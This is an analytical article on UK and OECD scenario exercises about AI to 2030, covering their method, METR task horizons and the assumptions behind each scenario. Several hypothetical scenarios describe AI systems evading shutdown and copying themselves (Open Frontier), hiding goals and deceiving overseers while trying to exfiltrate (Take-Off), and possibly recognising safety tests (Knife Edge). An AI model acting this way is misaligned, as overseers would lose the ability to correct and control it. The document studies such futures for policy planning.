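# Government and think-tank scenario exercises on the future of AI, and how their assumptions are reviewed

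## What scenario exercises are and why governments use them for AI

In a scenario exercise on artificial intelligence (AI), a government, international body or research institute describes several ways AI might develop, usually up to 2030, and works out how present plans would fare in each. Each scenario is a structured account of one plausible future, not a prediction. A scenario set is a group of contrasting scenarios that share underlying uncertainties. The UK government has published two such sets, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has published one, and several think tanks have written their own.

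Scenario writers suppose that something happens and work out what would follow. Scenarios are easy to confuse with forecasts, but a forecaster states what will probably happen, preferably with a number, and can turn out right or wrong. Someone making a projection extends a trend on the condition that it holds, and a risk assessor lists dangers and ranks them by likelihood and severity. For example, if the question is whether AI will do most remote office work by 2030, a forecaster might put the chance at 30%. Someone making a projection would extend the growth of recent years to estimate a date. A risk assessor would compare mass unemployment with cyberattacks and pandemics to decide which should get money first. A scenario writer would suppose that AI does most remote office work by 2030 and ask what then happens to income tax.

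The newer UK set, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), therefore doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and says that such uncertainty "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". This claim is too strong, because new data on AI arrive every month and rule out some futures. Critics of the practice also want probabilities attached. Even so, a ministry that plans only for the most likely future has no plan if a different one occurs.

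Governments use scenarios for AI partly because its future is hard to predict. Reports about what AI systems can do conflict, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank that has its own set of scenarios, adds that rapid feedback loops, such as AI speeding up AI research, limit the use of historical analogies. Decisions on schools, tax or the power grid also bind a country for longer than anyone can see ahead. Scenarios can also help departments coordinate. Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, wants the British scenarios to serve as "a shared baseline for cross-government thinking", so that the health department and the treasury do not plan for incompatible futures.

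The convention of leaving policy intervention out of scenarios often misleads newcomers. The Government Office for Science left all UK policy intervention out of its scenarios because they are used to test policy. A grim scenario in such a set therefore describes what might happen if the government did nothing new.

### Two uncertainties, four futures

Scenario writers begin with critical uncertainties: factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose course is unknown. Population growth in Britain to 2030 matters but is fairly predictable, so it would not qualify. The speed of AI progress would. For each critical uncertainty the writers draw an axis, a scale between two plausible extremes. With two axes, one for the speed of progress and one for how widely people can get at the best systems, the smallest useful scenario set looks like this:

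| | Wide access | Narrow access |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | Thousands of firms and many states run systems that outdo human experts. Gains spread quickly, and so does misuse. | A handful of companies control systems that outdo human experts. Other countries rent them or go without. |
| **Slow progress** | Useful but limited tools are cheap and everywhere. Suppliers compete on price. | Limited tools come from few suppliers at high prices. Countries depend on them and gain little. |

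The grid's usefulness depends on its axes, which should be independent of each other. If fast progress required so much money that only a few companies could afford it, the top left cell would describe a world that could hardly occur. The grid also can't show how the futures differ on anything its axes leave out. These axes leave out whether the systems do what their operators want, which many people would consider the most important question.

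Adding axes repairs the omission, but each new axis with two outcomes doubles the number of combinations, so three axes give eight and nine give 512. Exercises with more axes use morphological analysis, which lists all the combinations and discards those that contradict themselves. The Centre for Future Generations applied it to nine yes-or-no factors, encouraged by the method's earlier use in Norwegian security planning.

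### What planners do with a set

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises. The best known is the stress test, in which a team checks how a policy would perform in each scenario. Suppose a government wants every developer of a powerful AI model to obtain a licence. If access is narrow, inspectors deal with a handful of companies and the law has a fair chance of working. But if access is wide, anyone can copy and alter the models, and mainly honest people will comply. That failure could be disastrous if progress is fast, but only a nuisance if it is slow. The team then looks for what to start, stop or change today, who would gain or lose in each future, and which actions recur across several scenarios. For instance, better defences for hospital computers would probably help in all four scenarios.

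In backcasting, the team describes the future it would like in 2030 and works backwards to the present, step by step, to produce a roadmap. The team notes which steps the government controls and which it can only influence. The rationale is that officials who start from the present tend to propose policies already under consideration.

The remaining exercise tests plans against shocks, meaning unlikely events with large effects. The British guidance covers policies that fail unexpectedly, trends that stop, and events nobody expected. A policy might fail if governments and leading laboratories agreed on safety checks but then found that no one could evaluate a general-purpose system across all its applications. A trend might stop if the large technology companies lost their lead. The example of an unexpected event is universal support for common safety standards, which is worth including because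 good news can also disrupt a plan. In each case the team asks whether the shock would push the world towards one scenario or another, and what contingency plan would help.

### From RAND to Global Trends

The technique comes from the Cold War. In the 1950s Herman Kahn and others at the RAND Corporation, a research institute for the US Air Force, wrote out sequences of events that might start a nuclear war. Around 1970 planners at the oil company Shell, most famously Pierre Wack, brought scenarios into business and had managers think through a disruption of oil supplies before the crisis of 1973. Both organisations still produce scenario work, and the Centre for Future Generations used one study from each as a model. RAND's *Emerging Technology Beyond 2035* ties groups of technical breakthroughs to particular military contingencies, and Shell's *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* joins narratives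 to a numerical model of the energy system.

The best-known official series was *Global Trends*, which the US National Intelligence Council, the long-range analysis body within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), published from 1997. According to QOSHE's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, a column critical of the series' closure, a new edition appeared every four or five years and looked fifteen to twenty years ahead. ODNI said the series was meant to help policymakers prepare for "an array of possible futures" early in each administration, not to offer a specific prediction.

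*Global Trends 2040*, published in March 2021, was the last edition to appear. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the series, and rejected a finished draft of the next edition. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the reorganisation gives as grounds that the draft broke "professional analytic tradecraft standards" and advanced a political agenda contrary to the president's national security priorities. It does not identify the standards or the passages at issue. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials gave The New York Times a different motive: the material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without the draft, but the episode does show that a government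 can stop a foresight exercise if it dislikes an assumption.

The National Intelligence Council still exists, but it focuses on the nearer term. It helped prepare the annual threat assessment that ODNI (2026) produced in March, which describes threats to the US homeland first and then other threats by type and region. A risk assessment of this kind does not replace a set of contrasting futures.

### The task horizon

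AI scenario writers need a way to describe how capable AI systems are now and how capable they might become. Several sets of scenarios use the task horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. (METR calls it the "time horizon".) The task horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, most often 50%.

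METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times; where it lacks reliable times it uses estimates. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

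P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (ln h − ln t)))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% task horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers, as h · exp(−ln 4 / β), and so is not a fully independent measurement. Nor does a 50% horizon mean a coin toss on every task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks near that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest.

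*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure. The best models then had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The Government Office for Science cites a horizon of 12 hours for February 2026. In November 2026, METR extended its tests to much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the newest models can complete tasks of about a working week and that the doubling time has fallen to 3.6 months.

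This measure appeals to scenario writers because a minister can grasp "a week of an engineer's work" more easily than most benchmark scores, and because its steady doubling gives them a trend to extend to 2030. The British writers describe their capability trajectories partly in these terms. By 2030, AI systems complete tasks that would take an experienced person days in the slowest trajectory, a month or longer in the middle one, and any length of time in the fastest. They add that METR's data are one source among many and that no trajectory is a simple extrapolation from them.

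That caution is warranted because the tasks come mostly from software and related fields, are self-contained, and have answers that a program can check. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, who lacks an established employee's knowledge, and reports that AI agents do worse on messier tasks and when people grade the work as a whole. Horizons also vary greatly by field. In a January 2026 note for METR, a researcher who helped write the original paper puts horizons for using a computer by sight 40 to 100 times lower than for software. The researcher also corrects a common misreading of the horizon, which measures how much human labour a system can replace rather than how long the system runs. The system usually finishes far sooner than a person would.

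The November update included a task that calls for judgement, in which METR had models invent new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the daily business of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates of time horizons with companies' data on their own work. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the horizon in Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a different index, but it is hard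 to imagine an error large enough to close the gap.

Even for the kinds of tasks it covers, METR's time horizon is a better measure of how fast AI is improving than of how capable a given model is. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval is wide because there are too few hard tasks; of the 228 in the suite that METR (2026) released in January, only 31 take people eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human times in several ways and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A steady doubling time does not necessarily mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI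 time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### What counts as an assumption

An assumption in a scenario exercise may be a choice of factors, a range, a causal link, a starting point or a rule for extrapolation, and a reviewer has to look for each in a different place.

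A scenario exercise starts with the choice of factors, the step that attracts the least argument. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept nine, dropping those it considered mere causes or consequences of the others. It dropped job loss as a consequence of what AI systems can do. The Government Office for Science instead made labour displacement one of its six critical uncertainties, because it considered wide use of AI and loss of jobs to be separate matters. Neither choice is a mistake, but a labour ministry would find the Government Office for Science's set far more useful.

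A factor's range limits how much it can vary between scenarios. The lowest British score for capability still means AI systems substantially better than those of 2026, so no scenario in the set tests how a policy would work if AI stopped improving. The ranges of the Centre's yes-or-no factors are implicit in their definitions. Automated AI research counts as achieved only when AI speeds up the whole process at least threefold, so a speed-up of two and a half times counts as a "no".

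Scenario writers use assumptions about cause and effect to decide which combinations of developments to keep. The British writers generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, though they concede that law, culture or restricted access could break that link. The Centre excluded every future in which the US and China race for strategic advantage without automated AI research, reasoning that without such automation governments would not treat AI as so urgent a security matter. Its narratives therefore omit a whole group of futures that a reader who rejects this reasoning might consider plausible.

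The starting points of scenarios quickly become outdated. The Centre stopped adding new developments to its text in April 2025, when the best published task horizons were still an hour or two.

The rule for extrapolation can matter more than everything else. If a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 doubled every seven months, it would reach 5,120 hours by December 2030, or about two and a half years of one person's work. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach roughly half a million hours, or 250 years of work. It is not clear what a task of that length would be, and METR warns in its January note against reading much into horizons of months or years, since people do most work of that length together and the test tasks are solitary. The note's example is a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that allows successive doublings to become easier or harder. Changing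 that one parameter moves the arrival of an AI system that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

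## The UK government's scenario sets of 2023 and 2026

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has built two sets of AI scenarios, both looking ahead to 2030. It developed the first in a hurry in 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November, and published it in April 2025. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains the method in detail. The second set, from June 2026, reuses much of that method but changes most of the content.

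### How 32 combinations became five scenarios

GO-Science collected 27 specific uncertainties through desk research and workshops, such as whether AI systems will learn to improve themselves and whether countries will bring chip-making home. It then grouped them under five critical uncertainties: how capable AI is, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

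For each critical uncertainty, the team drew an axis with two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. The capability axis runs from AI systems that only respond to requests, under human supervision, to an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can set its own goals. AGI here means AI that performs at human level or better on most cognitive tasks. GO-Science admits that two outcomes per axis is an unrealistic simplification, but it used only two to keep the number of combinations manageable, and put the detail back when it wrote the narratives.

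Two outcomes on each of five axes give 32 combinations. The team compared each outcome with every outcome on the other axes and discarded the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted on the 13 to help the office choose five that were sufficiently diverse and interesting. Voting is a weak way to secure diversity, though, because diversity depends on the whole set, and voters who each pick their favourites may well end up with five similar scenarios.

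The consistency check relied on what the workshop experts believed about cause and effect. GO-Science reports that they thought high capability fitted best with controlled access, because big companies can pay for the computing power, and with low cooperation, because powerful AI might start an arms race. They matched high use with controlled access, because large firms are good at selling to a mass market, and with safe systems and high cooperation. They matched low capability with open access, because small developers would have time to catch up.

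All of these beliefs are open to doubt, and the one about how capability relates to safety is of little help. The experts matched unsafe systems with high capability, arguing that safety measures lag behind progress, but they also matched them with low capability, arguing that many weaker systems would be hard to regulate. Both arguments are reasonable, but together they imply that we can infer little about how safe AI is from how capable it is.

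### The arithmetic of morphological analysis

Morphological analysis tests pairs of outcomes instead of whole futures. If there are n axes with k outcomes each, then

combinations = kⁿ

pairwise checks = k² · n(n − 1)/2

With n axes and k outcomes on each, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of axes and k² ways to match the outcomes within each pair. The number of checks is the product of the two. Five axes with two outcomes each form ten pairs with four matches per pair, which makes 40 checks. The method saves no work at this size, because there are only 32 combinations to read through. But it gives a reason for every rejection, and rejecting one match removes all 8 combinations that contain it.

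Four rejections among the 40 judgements can therefore reduce the 32 possible futures to 13. If the experts ruled out high capability with high cooperation, 24 combinations would remain. Also ruling out high cooperation with unsafe systems would leave 20, then unsafe systems with high use would leave 16, and high use with open access would leave 13. These four rejections are only an illustration, and the workshop may have made others, but they agree with the experts' stated views, produce the right number and leave all five published scenarios in place.

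Checking pairs of axes saves work when there are more axes and finer scales. The 2026 set has six axes, each scored from 1 to 5, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, too many to read through. The 15 pairs of axes have 25 matches each, so they require only 375 checks. Each rejected match removes 625 combinations, or 4% of the total. For example, AI can hardly take over jobs in firms that barely use it, so we could rule out adoption scores of 1 or 2 with labour displacement scores of 4 or 5. This would reject four matches and remove 2,500 combinations.

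Checking outcomes two at a time can't catch a contradiction that arises only when three are combined. For example, very capable AI can be in wide use if many people lose their jobs, and it can coincide with few job losses if few firms use it. Wide use can also coincide with few job losses if the AI is weak. Every pair passes, yet very capable AI in wide use with few job losses needs a special explanation. One of the 2026 scenarios, Augmented Growth, comes close to this combination and explains it by having law and custom keep people in charge of most tasks.

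The Government Office for Science says it used the same method in 2026, but describes the check and the vote only as stages of the original work. For the update it reviewed the uncertainties, redrew the axes, rewrote four of the old scenarios and replaced the fifth. The figure of 375 is therefore how large a full check on the new axes would be, and the office does not report making one.

### The 2023 set

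GO-Science scored each of the five chosen scenarios from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on every axis. A high score for access means AI is open to many developers and users.

| 2023 scenario | Capability | Safety | Use | Cooperation | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
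| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers combine several narrow systems into autonomous agents that surprise the big laboratories, and criminals and terrorists exploit them within weeks. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, reliable but specialised systems put many people out of work. The "Wild West" scenario has a crowded market of middling systems, some from authoritarian states, and a lot of fraud. In the Knife Edge scenario, a large company launches what it calls AGI. The system passes the agreed safety checks, but evaluators can't tell whether it behaves well or has merely recognised that it is being tested. In AI Disappoints, progress is slow and investors move their money to fusion energy and quantum computing.

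Four of the five scenarios depart in some way from the combinations the experts thought fit best. Unpredictable Advanced AI combines high capability with open access, while AI Disappoints combines low capability with controlled access. AI Disrupts the Workforce and the Knife Edge scenario both combine high capability with a high safety score. These departures are defensible, because a set limited to the best-fitting combinations would describe the same one or two futures several times. They also mean that a scenario's inclusion doesn't show that the experts thought it likely.

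Scores from the 2023 set cannot be compared directly with those from the 2026 set. A capability score of 1 meant call-and-response tools in 2023, but in 2026 it means systems that outperform experts at software engineering and write nearly all code. The top of the scale also moved. In 2023, GO-Science treated a superintelligence produced by repeated self-improvement as a "wildcard", possible but unlikely by 2030. In one of the five main scenarios of 2026, AI systems improve themselves in rapid cycles and outperform experts at virtually everything.

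### Six axes and three capability trajectories

The 2026 set has six critical uncertainties, or axes, because the Government Office for Science separated job losses from adoption on the advice of reviewers. It also renamed the safety axis "security" and moved shortages of computing power and data from the access axis to the capability axis. The two ends of each axis are listed below.

| Axis | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
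|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities |
| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise the best systems | Many compete, and everyone can afford the best systems |
| Security | AI often evades human control, and misuse is severe and widespread | AI acts as intended, and misuse is rarer and milder |
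| Adoption | Use is regular but skewed to certain tasks, and AI has little autonomy | AI runs through business and daily life with great autonomy |
| Labour displacement | AI mostly assists workers and creates many new roles | AI mostly replaces workers and creates fewer new roles |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict | Rivals still compete but agree on shared standards |

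These are the limits the office considers plausible for 2030, not absolute ones. Even an adoption score of 1 means widespread use, because so many people already use AI.

The axes are far from independent, although the office's definition says they should be. For every axis, the office lists the ways in which it moves with the others. For instance, labour displacement tends to rise with adoption and capability, and also with security, because firms give trustworthy systems more freedom. The scores are best read together as a summary of each scenario, since a user can't realistically change one and leave the rest as they are.

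The Government Office for Science uses only three versions of AI capability, which it calls trajectories and scores 1, 3 and 5. In the lowest-scored trajectory, progress slows because of shortages of computing power, a lack of specialised data or the limits of current model designs. AI systems excel at work that a computer can check, such as programming, and match a competent assistant on well-defined tasks. They rarely produce original ideas and do not retain skills well after release. People still set the goals and negotiate.

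The middle trajectory continues the recent rate of progress. AI matches the average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does. It also automates a large share of AI research, but with diminishing returns as data and computing power run short. The fastest trajectory differs mainly in that automated AI research does not run into a bottleneck before 2030. It leads to better AI, which does better research, and systems learn continuously and compress decades of scientific progress into years.

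### The five scenarios of 2026

The scores below are those printed in the scenario narratives.

| 2026 scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
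| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The Government Office for Science scores Slow Burn inconsistently for access, giving it a 2 in an annex on changes since 2023 and a 3 in the narrative. The 3 fits better, because the narrative describes widespread affordability and a shrinking gap between open and closed systems.

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and the market value of AI companies falls. The fall holds back the British economy for a time but causes no recession. Developers then concentrate on selling the systems they have and compete on price. Firms hesitate to give AI much freedom because of unreliable systems, legal liability and a hostile public, and populist parties campaign against AI. Job losses stay mostly among junior staff, and cyber defences generally keep pace with attacks. China's energy supply and factories help it gain on the US. The office warns that slow progress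 might make institutions complacent, so that a later breakthrough could catch them unprepared.

Open Frontier shares the low capability of Slow Burn but has a different cause and a rougher outcome. Conflict disrupts the supply of chips, and businesses turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. These almost match the best proprietary systems, so Britain depends less on American suppliers, while most of the world outside the US and Europe uses Chinese AI. Criminals strip out the models' safeguards. Occasionally operators lose control of a system entirely, and it copies itself, gathers resources and evades shutdown. The office includes this loss of control in one of its two low-capability scenarios, although many people associate it only with superhuman machines. The office gives no likelihoods, but it expects the market for the best systems to remain highly concentrated,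 which comes close to calling Open Frontier unlikely.

Augmented Growth is the most optimistic of the five scenarios and the only one with entirely new themes. The Government Office for Science added it to balance risks with opportunities. In this scenario, dangerous incidents have frightened governments and companies into making real progress on safety, and allied countries agree on common standards, though they struggle to verify compliance. AI could do most remote work, but people still review its output and decide strategy. Most firms use it to produce more with the same staff. Shortages of electricity and data centres slow automation further, which gives workers time to adjust. But many workers lose their old skills and can't do their jobs when the systems fail.

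In Transformation Economy, AI is as capable as in Augmented Growth and nearly as secure, but firms hand whole projects over to it. Two American companies dominate the market. From 2029, British employers automate remote work in large, sudden steps, entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. There are mass protests, and AI becomes the decisive political issue. Together, the two scenarios suggest that the same technology may produce either rising wages or a slump, depending on who owns it and how much freedom employers give it.

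Take-Off combines the fastest trajectory with an arms race. The leading American companies have merged into a partnership with their government, which keeps the best systems to itself for about six months before releasing them to the public. China has nationalised its AI sector and is close behind. During training, the leading system has acquired hidden goals, including resistance to human control, and it deceives the people who look for them. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but its operators dismiss the concern because they fear losing the race. By then the AI has significant control over critical systems. The office considers human extinction or a comparable disaster possible if the scenario develops in its most extreme form after 2030.

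### Economic assumptions

The Government Office for Science publishes the economic assumptions behind each story. It compares the speed of adoption with earlier technologies where it can.

| Scenario | Pace of adoption | Firms using AI in earnest | Effect on British growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Like electrification in the early 20th century | A small proportion | Modest rise |
| Open Frontier | Like the internet in the early 21st century | A sizeable minority | Considerable rise |
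| Augmented Growth | Like smartphones in the 2010s | About half | Boom |
| Transformation Economy | Unprecedented | A majority | Fall |
| Take-Off | Unprecedented | Most | Rapid growth, very unequally shared |

In the Augmented Growth scenario, the economy might grow by as much as a third over the 2030s. That is only about 2.9% a year, which the office describes as a return to the growth rates of the early 2000s. The office assumes that AI makes workers more productive and that employers pay them more. Workers then spend the extra money in restaurants and on building work, which creates jobs that AI does not threaten.

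Growth falls in the Transformation Economy scenario even though productivity rises steeply. Unemployed and badly paid people buy less, which cancels nearly all the benefit. British firms also pay American companies to use their models, so much of the profit leaves the country. The state collects less income tax and spends more on welfare.

In Take-Off, unemployment is higher still, yet growth reaches the levels of the boom after the Second World War because asset owners spend heavily on luxuries and investors invest heavily in AI infrastructure in Britain. Economists call such growth K-shaped because some incomes rise while others fall. Whether mass unemployment brings a slump or a boom therefore depends largely on how much the people who gain spend, and whether they spend it in Britain. The scenario's assumption about this spending is bold, and a treasury official using the set should vary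 it before drawing any conclusion about tax revenue. The office says more modelling is under way on how automation affects productivity and growth.

The high-adoption scenarios depend on several conditions holding at once. The Government Office for Science assumes that the total computing power of AI chips keeps growing exponentially, training keeps becoming more efficient, and AI becomes much cheaper than a person for the same job. Britain must also keep its access to foreign models, and organisations must change how they work. The office calls these conditions highly uncertain and recommends tracking them. It also warns that shortages of energy, data or computing power may be a serious constraint in many futures, including ones where the narratives give them a minor role.

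### Missing combinations

Each scenario contains 15 pairs of scores, one for each pair of axes. No pair of scores occurs in more than one scenario, so the 2026 set covers 75 of the 375 possible pairs. Five scenarios cannot cover more than that, so the office could not avoid leaving gaps, but it matters where they fall.

Take-Off is the only scenario with the highest level of AI capability, and it also has the lowest security. If a plan fails in Take-Off, a department can't tell whether it failed because AI outperformed every expert or because AI resisted control. For example, officials may want to know whether retraining schemes would still help workers when AI does nearly everything better. This set lets them examine that question only in a world where a deceptive AI controls critical systems, and retraining seems to matter little there.

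The 2023 set allowed a comparison between two scenarios with a capability score of 5, Unpredictable Advanced AI, with a safety score of 1, and Knife Edge, with a safety score of 4. The Government Office for Science merged them into Take-Off because they overlapped, and lowered the safety score to 1. The merger can be defended because the score of 4 was doubtful, given that Knife Edge depends on whether anyone can trust the safety checks, and because the office expects security to lag further behind the faster AI improves. But these reasons show at most that a future with highly capable and secure AI is unlikely. The set is meant to disregard likelihood, so it should not leave out a future for being unlikely, especially the one safety researchers are working towards.

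None of the scenarios pairs high capability with low adoption either. Wherever capability is 3 or more, adoption is 4 or 5. The Government Office for Science assumed that more capable AI would be more widely adopted. It acknowledges in its list of limitations that this may not hold, in which case fewer people would lose their jobs. The 2023 set was more varied here too, because its Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario combined a capability of 5 with a use score of 2. The gap in the 2026 set is unfortunate because a government has far more influence over adoption at home than over the abilities of American and Chinese models.

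No scenario makes the best systems of the middle or fastest trajectory available to everyone, and the list of limitations does not mention this further gap. Only Open Frontier scores high for distribution and access, and it has the lowest capability. The Government Office for Science reasons that the best systems on the other two trajectories would need so much data and computing power that a few companies would control them. Yet it also reports that an open-weight model now appears about three months after a closed model of the same ability. If that interval held, anyone could download and alter powerful AI within months of its creation, and police and security services would surely want to test their plans against this possibility.

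Covering more combinations would not take many more scenarios. Six, if chosen for that purpose, are enough to include every combination of high and low ends for any two of the six axes. Some of the six would be implausible, so a usable set would probably need a few more scenarios or leave out some combinations. More simply, any department can take Transformation Economy, lower the adoption score from 5 to 1 and work out what else would have to change.

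The Government Office for Science states other limitations that come from the choice of axes. None of the six axes is mainly about society, so loneliness, inequality and education appear only in the sections on adoption and jobs. Job losses are covered more carefully in the narratives than the quality or security of the jobs that remain. Public trust has no axis, though the office thinks it might be one of the most important influences on adoption.

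### Futures without new British policy

Both sets leave out new UK policy, an approach GO-Science calls "policy off", so that officials can add their own policies and compare the results with the original scenario.

The rule makes the scenarios gloomier than any future Britain is likely to see. In 2023 GO-Science deliberately included no largely benign scenario, because most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would require government action. It also admitted that a government doing nothing until 2030 was implausible. When researchers showed the five scenarios to 32 members of the public, the participants preferred AI Disappoints, in which the technology achieves least. GO-Science acknowledges that the design of the scenarios probably influenced them, although they had also expressed more concern than excitement before seeing the scenarios.

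The rule also makes the scenarios less plausible. In Transformation Economy, AI has become the decisive issue in politics and unemployment has reached recession levels, yet the government still does nothing new. It is unclear whether the rule also applies to the Bank of England, which would normally cut interest rates when people stop spending. If the Bank could cut rates, growth might fall less.

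The rule excludes action by the UK government but leaves other governments free to act. In Take-Off, the US government takes charge of the best AI systems and China nationalises its AI companies. Augmented Growth, the most favourable scenario, seems to depend on some UK government action as well. Its common safety standards come from allies that include the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US), and Britain could hardly have helped establish international standards without having a policy on them. AI has also transformed public services in this scenario, which in Britain would require decisions by ministers. A department that uses Augmented Growth as a neutral baseline may therefore attribute to luck what would really be the work of diplomats and officials.

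### How the health department adapted the set

The Government Office for Science deliberately wrote broad scenarios and encourages departments to make their own versions. Its worked example is the Department of Health and Social Care's version, which kept the framework but treated high AI capability as given. The department reasoned that advanced AI will exist whatever the health service does, so the useful question is how Britain deploys it, governs it and gets value from it.

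The department then applied four of the remaining uncertainties to health and care. On access, it asked whether the system had the infrastructure and skills to use AI at scale, and whom the system would depend on for them. The security question was whether regulators could manage the risks without making Britain uncompetitive. On adoption, the department asked whether wider use would build up British expertise or tie hospitals to one supplier's platform. On global cooperation, it asked whether Britain should build its own AI or buy it, and how much say the country would have over international standards.

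The department selected Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future to put the system under more strain. It assessed each scenario first for readiness, value, national control and competitiveness, and then for its effects on the health and care systems, patients, staff and equity. Clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector said in interviews whether the scenarios were credible and what was missing. Analysts coded the anonymised transcripts by theme and used the results to revise the narratives.

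Using the same questions throughout made the three futures comparable, and the new definitions brought the exercise much closer to the decisions that health officials make. But fixing capability removed both scenarios in which AI progress slows. A health service might plan to train fewer radiologists because it expects AI to read most scans. That plan would fail if the systems remained less reliable than hoped, and the mistake would take years to correct because doctors take years to train.

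The selection also fits poorly with the department's question of how deeply the health system would take up AI, because all three scenarios it kept have adoption scores of 4 or 5. Unless the revisions changed this, the exercise included no future in which excellent AI exists but hospitals barely use it. That is one of the easier futures to imagine, given old computer systems, cautious regulators and patients who often prefer a human doctor.

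## The OECD's four trajectories to 2030

The OECD's scenarios vary only in how capable the best AI systems become. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sorts possible futures into four classes, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The British writers made access, security, adoption and international cooperation separate axes, but in the OECD scenarios these matter only if they speed up or slow AI development.

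The paper was published in February 2026 and uses evidence up to October 2025. Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed specialists and extrapolated measured trends. They did not assign probabilities to the four trajectories. Because it is a working paper, it does not express the official view of the OECD or its members.

### The four classes

If progress stalls, the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025, though they are easier to use and built into more products. They quickly finish tasks that take a person hours, but they need detailed instructions and checking and still make up facts. If progress slows, AI systems become useful assistants that handle clearly defined jobs of hours or days. They seldom make up facts, but they have difficulty learning new skills after release, and robots stay mostly in warehouses and laboratories.

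If progress continues, AI improves as much between 2025 and 2030 as it did between 2020 and 2025. Systems carry out digital projects that would take a person about a month, while people set only the direction and the limits. The systems learn on the job to some extent, through stored notes, very long working memory and frequent retraining. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at nearly all mental work, pursues broad goals and revises them when circumstances change. Robots are still worse than people at most jobs, except for robots designed for one particular job.

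The last three classes closely match the three British capability trajectories. The first, a stall, has no British counterpart, and progress since October 2025 has made it hard to defend.

Each class can have several causes. Progress might stall because larger models stop improving, because investors lose patience, because the public objects, or because a government stops development, on purpose or by accident. The OECD scenarios therefore have no equivalent of the British rule of leaving out new domestic policy. A finance ministry would want to know the cause, since a technical limit would affect every country and a national ban only one, but both fall into the same class.

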